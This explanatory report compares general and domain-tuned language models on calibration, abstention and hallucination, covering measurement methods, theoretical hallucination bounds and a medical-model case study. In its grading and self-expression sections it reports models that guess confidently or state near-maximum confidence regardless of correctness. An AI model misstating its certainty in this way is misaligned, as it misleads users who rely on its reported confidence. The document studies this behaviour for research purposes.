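# Training breadth, calibration and honesty about uncertainty: general and specialised language models compared

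## What do calibration, abstention and hallucination measure, and what makes a model broad or specialised?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it to do this on an enormous collection of text. Everything after that is post-training: instruction tuning, which uses sample requests with good replies; preference training, which uses judgements about which of two replies is better; and reinforcement learning, which uses a score to reward some replies over others. A general model is trained on many subjects in the first stage and many kinds of task afterwards. Hospitals, law firms and banks often want a narrower model, so developers also fine-tune general models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A model fine-tuned on data from a single field is called a domain-tuned model.

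Buyers and researchers mostly compare general and specialised models on accuracy, for example by the share of medical exam questions each gets right. Accuracy doesn't measure how reliably a model marks uncertain answers as guesses. That matters because a doctor can look up a wrong answer marked as a guess, but may act on it if the model states it with full assurance. Researchers use other measures to test whether broad or narrow training makes this marking more reliable, and those measures can give conflicting results on the same set of answers.

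### Where a confidence figure comes from

In this literature, confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that an answer is right. Language models do not output this number by default, so researchers use three common methods to extract it.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read it from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. On a multiple-choice exam, the model's confidence in option C is the probability it assigns to the letter C. For a longer answer, the token probabilities have to be combined. Multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores, so a common choice is the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as exp[(1/m) Σ ln pᵢ] for an answer of m tokens.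 For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71.

Another way to get a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and a percentage, such as "85%". The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, so the figure need not match the token probabilities.

Researchers can also ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and group the answers by meaning. If seven of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this method by measuring how widely the answers are spread across all the groups, not just the size of the largest. Both methods multiply the computation required by the number of samples.

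Researchers' choice among these methods depends on their access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods: ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement and four use stated confidence. Sixteen require the model's internal numbers, so they work only on models whose developers have released those numbers. The other 11 need only the output text. This is one reason much of the detailed evidence on calibration comes from open models.

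Token probability, agreement between samples and stated confidence can give very different figures for the same answer. Suppose a user asks which vitamin deficiency causes pellagra, and the model would write "niacin" with probability 0.45, "vitamin B3" with probability 0.45, and something wrong with probability 0.10. Niacin is vitamin B3, so about nine samples in ten would agree, although each wording has a token probability of only 0.45. If asked for its confidence, the model might well state 99%. The figures differ because token probability measures how likely one wording is, agreement measures how likely one meaning is to recur, and the stated figure reflects what the model learned to write when a prompt asks for a percentage. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the same point about wording with the capital of France, which a model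 may give as "Paris" or "It's Paris". They add up the probability of all the phrasings that share a meaning, and estimate that sum by sampling. High agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model that has thoroughly learned a false fact will repeat it in every sample.

Confidence readings also depend on how they are measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked small Qwen models to state their confidence in three formats, and the scores barely correlated across formats. A claim that fine-tuning raised or lowered a model's confidence therefore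 means little without the measure and prompt used.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, write this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Calibration applies to collections of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show that 80% was the correct confidence.

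The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is common), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

A perfect ECE is zero. Suppose two models answer the same 100 exam questions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each gives all its answers the same confidence. Model A is 95% confident and gets 80 right, while Model B is 72% confident and gets 70 right. Each model's answers all fall into one bin, so its ECE is the difference between its confidence and its accuracy, which is 0.15 for A and 0.02 for B. A is more accurate but worse calibrated. Someone who trusts A's stated confidence would expect 5 errors and get 20, while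 someone who trusts B's would expect 28 and get 30. A is overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

The simplifying assumption matters. If B instead gave 94% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and got 35 right in each half, its mean confidence would still be 72% and its accuracy 70%. But it would be overconfident by 24 points on the first half and underconfident by 20 on the second, giving an ECE of 0.22. Researchers bin the answers because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an overall average. However, ECE is sensitive to the width of the bins, as Li and colleagues also warn.

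The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and again lower is better. In the original example, A scores 0.183 and B scores 0.210, so A does better on the Brier score even though B does better on ECE for the same answers.

A decomposition that Ghosh and colleagues adopt from weather forecasting explains why. The Brier score equals reliability error, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Reliability error is the squared calibration gap, 0.0225 for A and 0.0004 for B. Resolution is higher when confidence varies with actual accuracy, and it is zero for both models because neither varies its stated confidence. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is the share right times the share wrong, or 0.16 for A and 0.21 for B. A gets the better score because it makes fewer mistakes, which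 outweighs its poor calibration.

ECE also depends on accuracy. If a third model also gave 95% confidence on every question but got only 70% right, its ECE would be 0.25 against A's 0.15, even though both models expressed the same confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* and propose ways around it. The strictest compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, so that their accuracy is equal. A looser one reweights the stronger model's right and wrong answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. This matters when comparing a specialist with a general model, because fine-tuning changes accuracy, and that change can be mistaken for a change in calibration.

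No calibration measure captures discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model B, with 72% confidence in every answer, is like a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain each morning. The figure is nearly correct, but it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella or, in B's case, for finding the 30 wrong answers. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5, the score of both A and B, is no better than a coin toss.

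A model can also be poorly calibrated but rank its answers perfectly. Suppose A had put 96% on its 80 right answers and 91% on its 20 wrong ones. Its mean confidence would still be 95%, and its ECE with ten bins would still be 0.15 because all the answers fall in the top bin. But its AUROC would be 1, and a user who discarded every answer below 95% would remove all the errors and keep all the right answers. (With twenty bins, ECE would rise to 0.21 for the same answers.) Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor ranking. A developer with some graded answers can rescale the confidence figures afterwards, but rescaling that keeps their order doesn't change the ranking.

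### Abstention and hallucination

A system also needs discrimination to decline questions sensibly. It can answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise reply "I don't know". If its confidence is the same on every question, any threshold lets through either all the answers or none.

Abstention here means declining to answer because knowledge or information is lacking, though the term is often used more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes refusals because a request is unsafe or asks for a personal opinion. By that definition, a medical chatbot that will not discuss a lethal dose has abstained, but its refusal is no evidence about its knowledge of pharmacology. Studies that pool the two kinds of refusal are therefore hard to use for the present question. Wen and colleagues also describe partial abstention,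 where a reply disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. Whether a grader counts such a reply as an answer or a refusal can change a model's score.

Two more invented models, C and D, sit a 100-question exam on which declining is allowed.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong | 18 | 9 |
| Declined | 2 | 21 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 98% | 79% |
| Accuracy on the questions answered | 82% | 89% |
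| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 30% |
| Right minus wrong | 62 | 61 |

C has the higher accuracy, but of the 20 questions it did not get right, it answered 18 wrongly and abstained on two. Of the 30 questions D did not get right, it answered nine wrongly and abstained on the rest. The share of non-correct questions answered wrongly is therefore 90% for C and 30% for D. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of factual knowledge across six domains, calls this share the "hallucination rate". It also counts partly correct answers as non-correct, but this example has no partly correct answers.

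The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. C has a rate of 90% but is wrong on 18 questions in 100. The number of questions counted in the rate shrinks as the model learns more. A model with 98 right answers, two wrong and none declined would have a rate of 100% and would still be the safest of the three for most purposes. It makes sense to read the rate next to the share of all questions answered wrongly.

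More abstention isn't always better either, since a model that declines every question makes no errors but also gives no answers. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining. C and D are practically tied on this index, which treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. If a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a right answer is good, D comes out ahead, and in medicine or law an error can easily be far worse than that. The table doesn't show how many of D's 21 refusals were needless. Telling caution from over-caution would require a separate judgement, for each refused question, of whether D would have answered correctly.

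A hallucination, which some researchers call a confabulation, is a plausible but false or unsupported statement given as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the term. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation first used it for output that strayed from the source text, whether or not it was true. Later researchers extended it to output that is false about the world. These two definitions can conflict. If a clinical note records a dose of 50 mg where the standard dose is 5 mg, a summary that silently writes 5 mg contains a hallucination by the first definition, even though it corrects an error according to a pharmacology textbook. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring hallucination has to state what they treat as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. This matters for tools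 that search a library of documents before answering, because an answer can match the retrieved document and still be wrong, or be correct without appearing in it.

A hallucination rate also depends on whether graders account for hedging. "The dose is 5 mg" and "the dose is probably 5 mg, but check" express different levels of confidence. A grader who marks both simply as wrong discards that difference, which is needed to measure calibration.

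### Knowing and saying

Li and colleagues divide honesty in language models into self-knowledge, the ability to distinguish what the model knows from what it doesn't, and self-expression, the ability to convey what it knows faithfully in its output. We can use both terms without deciding whether a model has beliefs. We can test self-knowledge by checking whether some signal from the model, such as agreement among its samples or a pattern in its internal activity, predicts which answers are right. For uncertainty, self-expression then means that the model's wording reflects that signal.

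A model can have information about which of its answers are right without expressing it. For example, its sampled answers might agree on questions it gets right and vary on questions it gets wrong, while its stated confidence is always 95%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes something close to this as usual for instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which tend to state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right. The opposite failure is a model that appends "please consult a professional" to every reply. It expresses the same doubt about right and wrong answers, so the doubt carries no information about which are right.

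To be honest about uncertainty, a model needs an underlying signal of how likely it is to be right, and it needs to express that signal accurately. Training could damage either one alone. If fine-tuning has spoilt only the expression, a developer can still recover usable confidence by sampling or by reading token probabilities, but not if it has spoilt the signal itself. A study that measures only stated percentages cannot distinguish these cases.

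### What "broad" and "specialised" can mean

The claim that broad models are more or less honest can mean different things, depending on what is broad. It may be the pretraining data, which can cover the whole web or only biomedical papers. It may be the post-training tasks, which can include translation, coding, arithmetic and conversation, or only exam questions from one subject. Or it may be the range of questions the finished system accepts, which a developer can narrow with a filter or instructions without changing the model.

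A model's pretraining data, its post-training and the range of questions it accepts often differ in breadth. A model can be pretrained on text from across the web, fine-tuned only on medical questions, and still accept a question about tax law. A hospital's assistant can run on a model with broad pretraining and post-training but decline every question outside medicine. These kinds of breadth could also have different effects. Broad pretraining could affect how much a model knows about the limits of its knowledge, and varied post-training could affect how it expresses doubt. Accepting a wider range of questions changes the test itself, because the system meets more questions it cannot answer.

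The term "specialist" is just as loose. Developers train a few specialist models from scratch on text from one field. More often, they make a domain-tuned model by giving a general model further training in the field. For example, Tsinghua C3I Lab made *Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical* by training Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's general model with 8 billion parameters, on 410,000 biomedical instruction samples and more than 100,000 preference examples. Other domain-tuned models get further next-word training on journal articles or clinical guidelines. These kinds of training may affect a model's confidence differently.

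Specialist products, meaning tools sold for one field, often combine a general model with a search over curated documents, so their weights may be entirely general. Doctorina, a clinical system tested in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), has separate components for questioning the patient, drafting recommendations and finding references. These were configured to use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and smaller versions of these models. A result for such a product is evidence about the whole system and does not show how narrower training affects a model.

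To learn how specialisation affects calibration, researchers need to compare a domain-tuned model with the general model it was made from. Researchers commonly compare a medical model of 7 or 70 billion parameters with the leading general model of the time instead. Those two models also differ in size, age, first-phase data and post-training, any of which could explain a gap in calibration. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to accuracy claims for medical models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared twelve medical models with their own base models, which had the same architecture and size. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap the other, and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. They caution that developers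 of general models rarely disclose their training data, which may already include the medical text used to make the specialist.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares UltraMedical with a general Llama model and points out that such a matched pair holds architecture and scale fixed, but not the training data or fine-tuning procedure. The choice of general model also matters. The paper used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, while UltraMedical's model card lists plain Llama-3.1-8B as its base. The two may therefore be separate fine-tunes of the same base model, rather than one being a fine-tune of the other.

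Fine-tuning might also disturb a model's confidence whatever the subject of the training data. A third model would be needed to separate the effect of narrowing from the effect of further training. It would be trained from the same parent by the same procedure, with the same amount of data, but from many fields. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled variant of their own but gave up because the resulting models were not reliable enough to use.

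## Is there a theoretical reason why broad coverage should cost honesty?

Two lines of mathematical work suggest that models with broader coverage must make more things up. The first ties a model's hallucination rate to the share of facts that its training text mentions only once. The second proves that, in an abstract model of learning, a system often can't produce every valid statement without also producing invalid ones. Both concern the breadth of a model's output, and neither shows that training on many subjects makes a model less honest. In both cases, a model can avoid these errors if it is able to answer "I don't know".

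### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied base models, which have had only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. They asked how often such a model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their answer applies to arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. It does not apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers that were not in its training text.

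The argument rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the mentions of facts in a training set are of facts that appear only once, then about 20% of the mentions in new text from the same source will be of facts the model has never seen. A good predictor of text therefore gives about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. But it can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates will be false.

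Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, that each contains at most one fact, and that all these facts are true. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The proof relies most on this last assumption, which fails wherever there is a pattern to learn. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can guess next Tuesday's lunch correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements are likelier than others, up to a fixed factor, but the guarantee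 weakens as that factor grows.

The bound does not explain some hallucinations, including invented references, which are among the best-known failures of language models. Authors and indexes repeat the details of published papers many times. Few references should therefore appear only once, and the bound for references should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason models still invent them.

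### From judging statements to generating them

A later argument also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that generating valid text is in a sense harder than recognising it. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training source and half are random errors. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The model's label is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The theorem is then:

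error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total the training source assigns to them.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can fail the test. First, it can accept an error. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model accepts it only if it would generate it with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. Second, it can reject a valid statement because it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. If the model is calibrated, its total probability on all statements at or below this threshold roughly matches the source's total. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, so the rest must fall on errors.

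This result lets researchers carry over what they already know about why classifiers fail. One cause is a poor model of the task, as when a system that reads text in tokens has to count letters. Another is the absence of any pattern, as with birthdays. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

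N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong date for at least 18% of birthday questions. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of roughly 20%.

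The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions concern four million well-known people, five people in six appear only once, even though the singleton rate is still 20%. The 18% also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people would get wrong dates far more often.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the dataset. With one million mentions instead of 100 million, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The theorem guarantees less about small datasets, but this doesn't mean that they cause fewer hallucinations.

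### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" to compare how often a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in text. Of the statements that a calibrated model generates with probability z, the average frequency in natural text is also z. The usual sense compares confidence in an answer with the accuracy of such answers, and a reader who assumes it could take the paper's title to mean that well-founded confidence causes falsehoods.

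A base model with no information about someone's birthday is calibrated in this sense if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which accurately represents its ignorance. A hallucination occurs when the software picks one date at random and states it as fact. If a user then asked how confident the model was and it wrote "0.3%", its stated confidence would also be well calibrated.

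A model's calibration error can be unrelated to how often it hallucinates. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. A model that is always right and always reports 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error. The singleton bound therefore does not limit how well a model can report its uncertainty.

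Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense because it penalises the model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model's total probability on the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. Successful pretraining should therefore leave δ near zero. Post-training has other goals, so δ can grow, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate.

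A model that abstains therefore escapes the bound. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Kalai, describes a model that always answers "I don't know". This model never errs, but it gives that reply a probability of 1, while the training text contains it far less often. As a result, δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer sets a minimum error rate. A more useful model would give the birthdays it has learned and decline the rest. In the example above, it would decline about a fifth of the questions, probably far more often than people do in ordinary text. It would imitate its training data poorly but be a better source of information. The 2025 preprint accordingly describes hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Its example of a system that avoids hallucination combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator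 and declines everything else.

Poor calibration alone isn't enough to prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting a model can avoid all hallucination only if it gives no probability to statements outside its training data. If it spreads probability widely over unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. The model can still safely abstain as long as "I don't know" is among the training statements. They add that feedback on whether outputs are true might reduce hallucination even in models that go beyond their data.

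Experiments support the point about calibration. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that limiting how much a model can retain about any single training example made models both less calibrated and more prone to hallucinate. Losing calibration reduces hallucination only if the probability moves to abstentions or to facts the model has learned.

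### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

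Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Their remedy builds on an old idea from human exams, deducting points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

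p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.2 points on average under a penalty of 3, but loses a full point under a penalty of 9.

The rule changes the ranking of the invented models C and D from the previous section. C got 80 questions right and 18 wrong, while D got 70 right and 9 wrong.

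| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 62 | 61 |
| 75% | 3 | 26 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | −82 | −11 |

At the highest penalty, both would have scored better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, and the software replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead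 of declining. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the questions included the penalty, which is a sign of strong overconfidence.

This incentive doesn't depend on how many subjects a model covers. A developer who picks the version with the best exam accuracy rewards guessing just as much in a medical model as in a general one. The penalty rule would help either kind, provided the model has some signal of which answers are likely to be right.

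### Valid output and full coverage

The second line of theory concerns what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced the problem, which they call language generation in the limit. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, which can represent all true statements. The learner has a collection of candidate languages but doesn't know which one is the target. It receives valid strings one at a time, and would eventually receive them all. After each one, it must output a valid string that it hasn't yet received. It succeeds if it stops making errors after some finite number of steps.

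Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that for most collections, no learner can identify the target language. But their learner's output narrows as it learns to avoid errors, and they left open whether a learner could have both validity and breadth.

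Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a learner can't have breadth and also avoid errors when no learner could identify the target language, which is the case for most collections of languages. They define breadth strictly, requiring that the learner's range of possible outputs eventually include every valid string it hasn't received. Either property is easy to get alone, since a system that can output any string has full breadth and one that only repeats its training examples makes no errors (*PAC Learning to Sample*, 2026). The theorem applies to any learner for which a program could check whether a given string is among its possible outputs. That includes every system that writes one token at a time, as today's language models do.

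Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one, and the learner doesn't know which. Producing valid output is easy, because a learner that names a different unseen number each time makes at most one error. Full coverage is harder, because a number that hasn't appeared yet, such as 7, may be forbidden or may appear later. A learner that keeps 7 among its possible outputs will always have an invalid one if 7 is forbidden, while a learner that drops 7 lacks full coverage if 7 is valid.

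The loss of coverage in this example can be tiny. If the learner leaves out only the smallest number it hasn't yet seen, its range will eventually contain no errors and will never lack more than one valid number. The theorem rules out perfect coverage, but it doesn't show that honesty requires giving up much coverage. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that allowing a finite number of omissions doesn't help a learner whose range must eventually stop changing. This result doesn't apply to the learner in the example because, if all the numbers are valid, it never stops changing which one it leaves out.

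The result also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. A learner that also receives invalid strings marked as invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during post-training could supply such labelled examples.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) measures the trade-off more finely, by allowing a learner to keep making errors forever but limiting the share of steps at which it does. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that a learner can handle at that rate but no lower. For some collections, a learner may never produce a single valid string. But these collections are all uncountable. If a computer program defines each candidate language, the collection is countable, so this hierarchy of error rates has little bearing on practical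 systems. For countable collections, they cite an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors and still generates at least half of the target language, measured as a long-run density. Half is the most that any learner can guarantee, since the examples it receives may take up the other half and it can't repeat them.

The answer changes under other definitions of breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) ranks strings by priority and requires the learner to produce them in good time. Under that requirement, hallucinations can become rare but can't disappear.

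None of these models rewards the learner for declining to answer. A system that always gave the same safe reply would make no errors but would have almost no breadth, so abstaining is one way of giving up coverage. On this reading, the theorems describe a choice between answering everything and being right. They do not rule out a language model that answers a broad range of questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest.

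### What the theorems predict for specialists and general models

These results support a claim about broad training only if more varied training data contains more one-off facts, which isn't necessarily the case. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, separate variety from one-off facts with training sets of four examples. A set with two examples on iron–oxygen compounds and two on silicon–oxygen compounds has no one-offs, while a set with one on iron and three on silicon covers the same two subjects but has a one-off rate of 25%.

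They also fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters to propose chemical formulas, using training sets with different shares of one-offs. As the share rose, the model produced more hallucinations and also more correct formulas that it had never seen. All the training data came from one field, so narrow coverage did not prevent the rise in hallucinations. In a separate test, they raised the share of one-offs while holding the variety of the data fixed, and correct discoveries still increased. That test didn't measure hallucinations, so it gives direct evidence that one-offs affect discoveries independently of variety, but not that they affect hallucinations in the same way.

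For a specialist asked about rare facts in its own field, the prediction depends on what the extra training text contains. Kalai and Vempala show that their bound applies separately to each type of fact, with its own one-off rate and its own miscalibration. Suppose a general training set mentions facts about rare diseases ten million times, and three million of those are one-offs. Leaving aside the small terms, the minimum error rate for a calibrated base model is 30%. A developer then adds another ten million mentions:

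- If they come from textbooks that repeat two million of the one-offs and otherwise cover well-known facts, one million one-offs remain among 20 million mentions, and the minimum falls to 5%.
- If they come from case reports that add seven million new one-offs, there are ten million among 20 million, and the minimum rises to 50%.

The second specialist's 50% applies to a mix of questions that matches the new text, which contains more obscure facts. The model hasn't become worse at the old questions. Specialist training should therefore help most where it repeats facts that general text rarely mentions.

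A general model's minimum error rate is an average of these rates, weighted by the number of questions on each subject. If 100 of its 1,000 questions are medical, with a minimum error rate of 5%, and 900 concern local history, with a minimum of 30%, the overall minimum is 27.5%. A medical system that declines everything outside medicine would have a minimum of 5% on the questions it answers. If both had learned from the same medical text, they would have the same minimum on medical questions, so the gap between their overall rates would come from the range of questions they accept. The general model could close that gap by declining the local history questions it can't answer, if it can identify them.

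These figures describe idealised base models. The domain-tuned models on the market have been through post-training, so their δ is unknown and may be large enough to leave no guaranteed minimum error rate. Small datasets weaken the bound further. UltraMedical has 410,000 instruction samples. For a model trained only on that many examples, the sampling term alone is about 0.18, so the bound would guarantee no minimum error rate if the singleton rate were below 18%. Fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model may also affect hallucination in ways that these theorems don't cover.

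Specialist products that search a library can also avoid the bound, because they can look up a fact that appears only once in the library. Kalai and Vempala see a case for consulting a fact database even when its contents come entirely from the training data. However, Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that when a search doesn't produce a confident answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

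## Are domain-tuned models better or worse calibrated in their own field?

Domain tuning has no consistent effect on a model's calibration in its own field. Some medical models are more overconfident than their general counterparts and others are less so, depending on the general model, the size of the two models and the test. Few studies compare a domain-tuned model with the exact general model it came from, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons between less closely related models.

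### One pair of models in detail

Keng and Sun compared a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a medical one, UltraMedical, on two tests built from patients' records. In the definition test, the model reads a medical term in a clinical note and picks its meaning from five options. In the jargon test, it decides whether a layperson would understand a term in a note. The general model got 76.1% of the definitions right and UltraMedical 74.1%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. On the jargon test, where guessing would score 50%, the general model got 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%.

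Keng and Sun then plotted each model's confidence against its accuracy. The general model was better calibrated on both tests. UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence mainly when its confidence was high, which is when a user would be most inclined to trust it.

On the jargon test, the two models gave different answers to 565 of the 2,990 questions, and in 563 of these UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general model answered "not jargon". The general model was right on 368 of the 565 and UltraMedical on 197. In these disagreements, all but one of UltraMedical's errors were false positives, meaning that it called an ordinary word jargon, and all but one of the general model's were false negatives. For example, UltraMedical called "vaccination" jargon, and the general model missed the surgical sense of "dressings". This pattern would arise if the two models had similar information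 about each word but UltraMedical needed less evidence to answer "jargon".

UltraMedical also made its errors with more confidence. A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting its scores to probabilities. With two options, a gap of m between the logits gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). On the questions that only UltraMedical got wrong, its average gap was 3.04, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. On the questions that only the general model got wrong, the average gap was 1.64, or about 84%. For "vaccination", UltraMedical's gap was 5.75, or 99.7%.

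To find where this confidence came from, Keng and Sun split each model's logits into contributions from 1,056 internal components and measured how accurate each would be if it alone chose the answer. The same four components were the most accurate in both models on the definition test, and the rankings on the jargon test were also similar. They then used 1,200 practice questions to learn a new weight for each component's contribution, leaving the models themselves unchanged. This raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon test from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general model's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. In UltraMedical, the new weights almost eliminated two components that pushed strongly towards "jargon", although both were among the most accurate on the definition test.

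UltraMedical therefore seems to hold much the same information as the general model but to rely too heavily on part of it. The evidence is incomplete because the method measures only what each component adds directly to the output, so it would not detect a change that affected the output through later layers.

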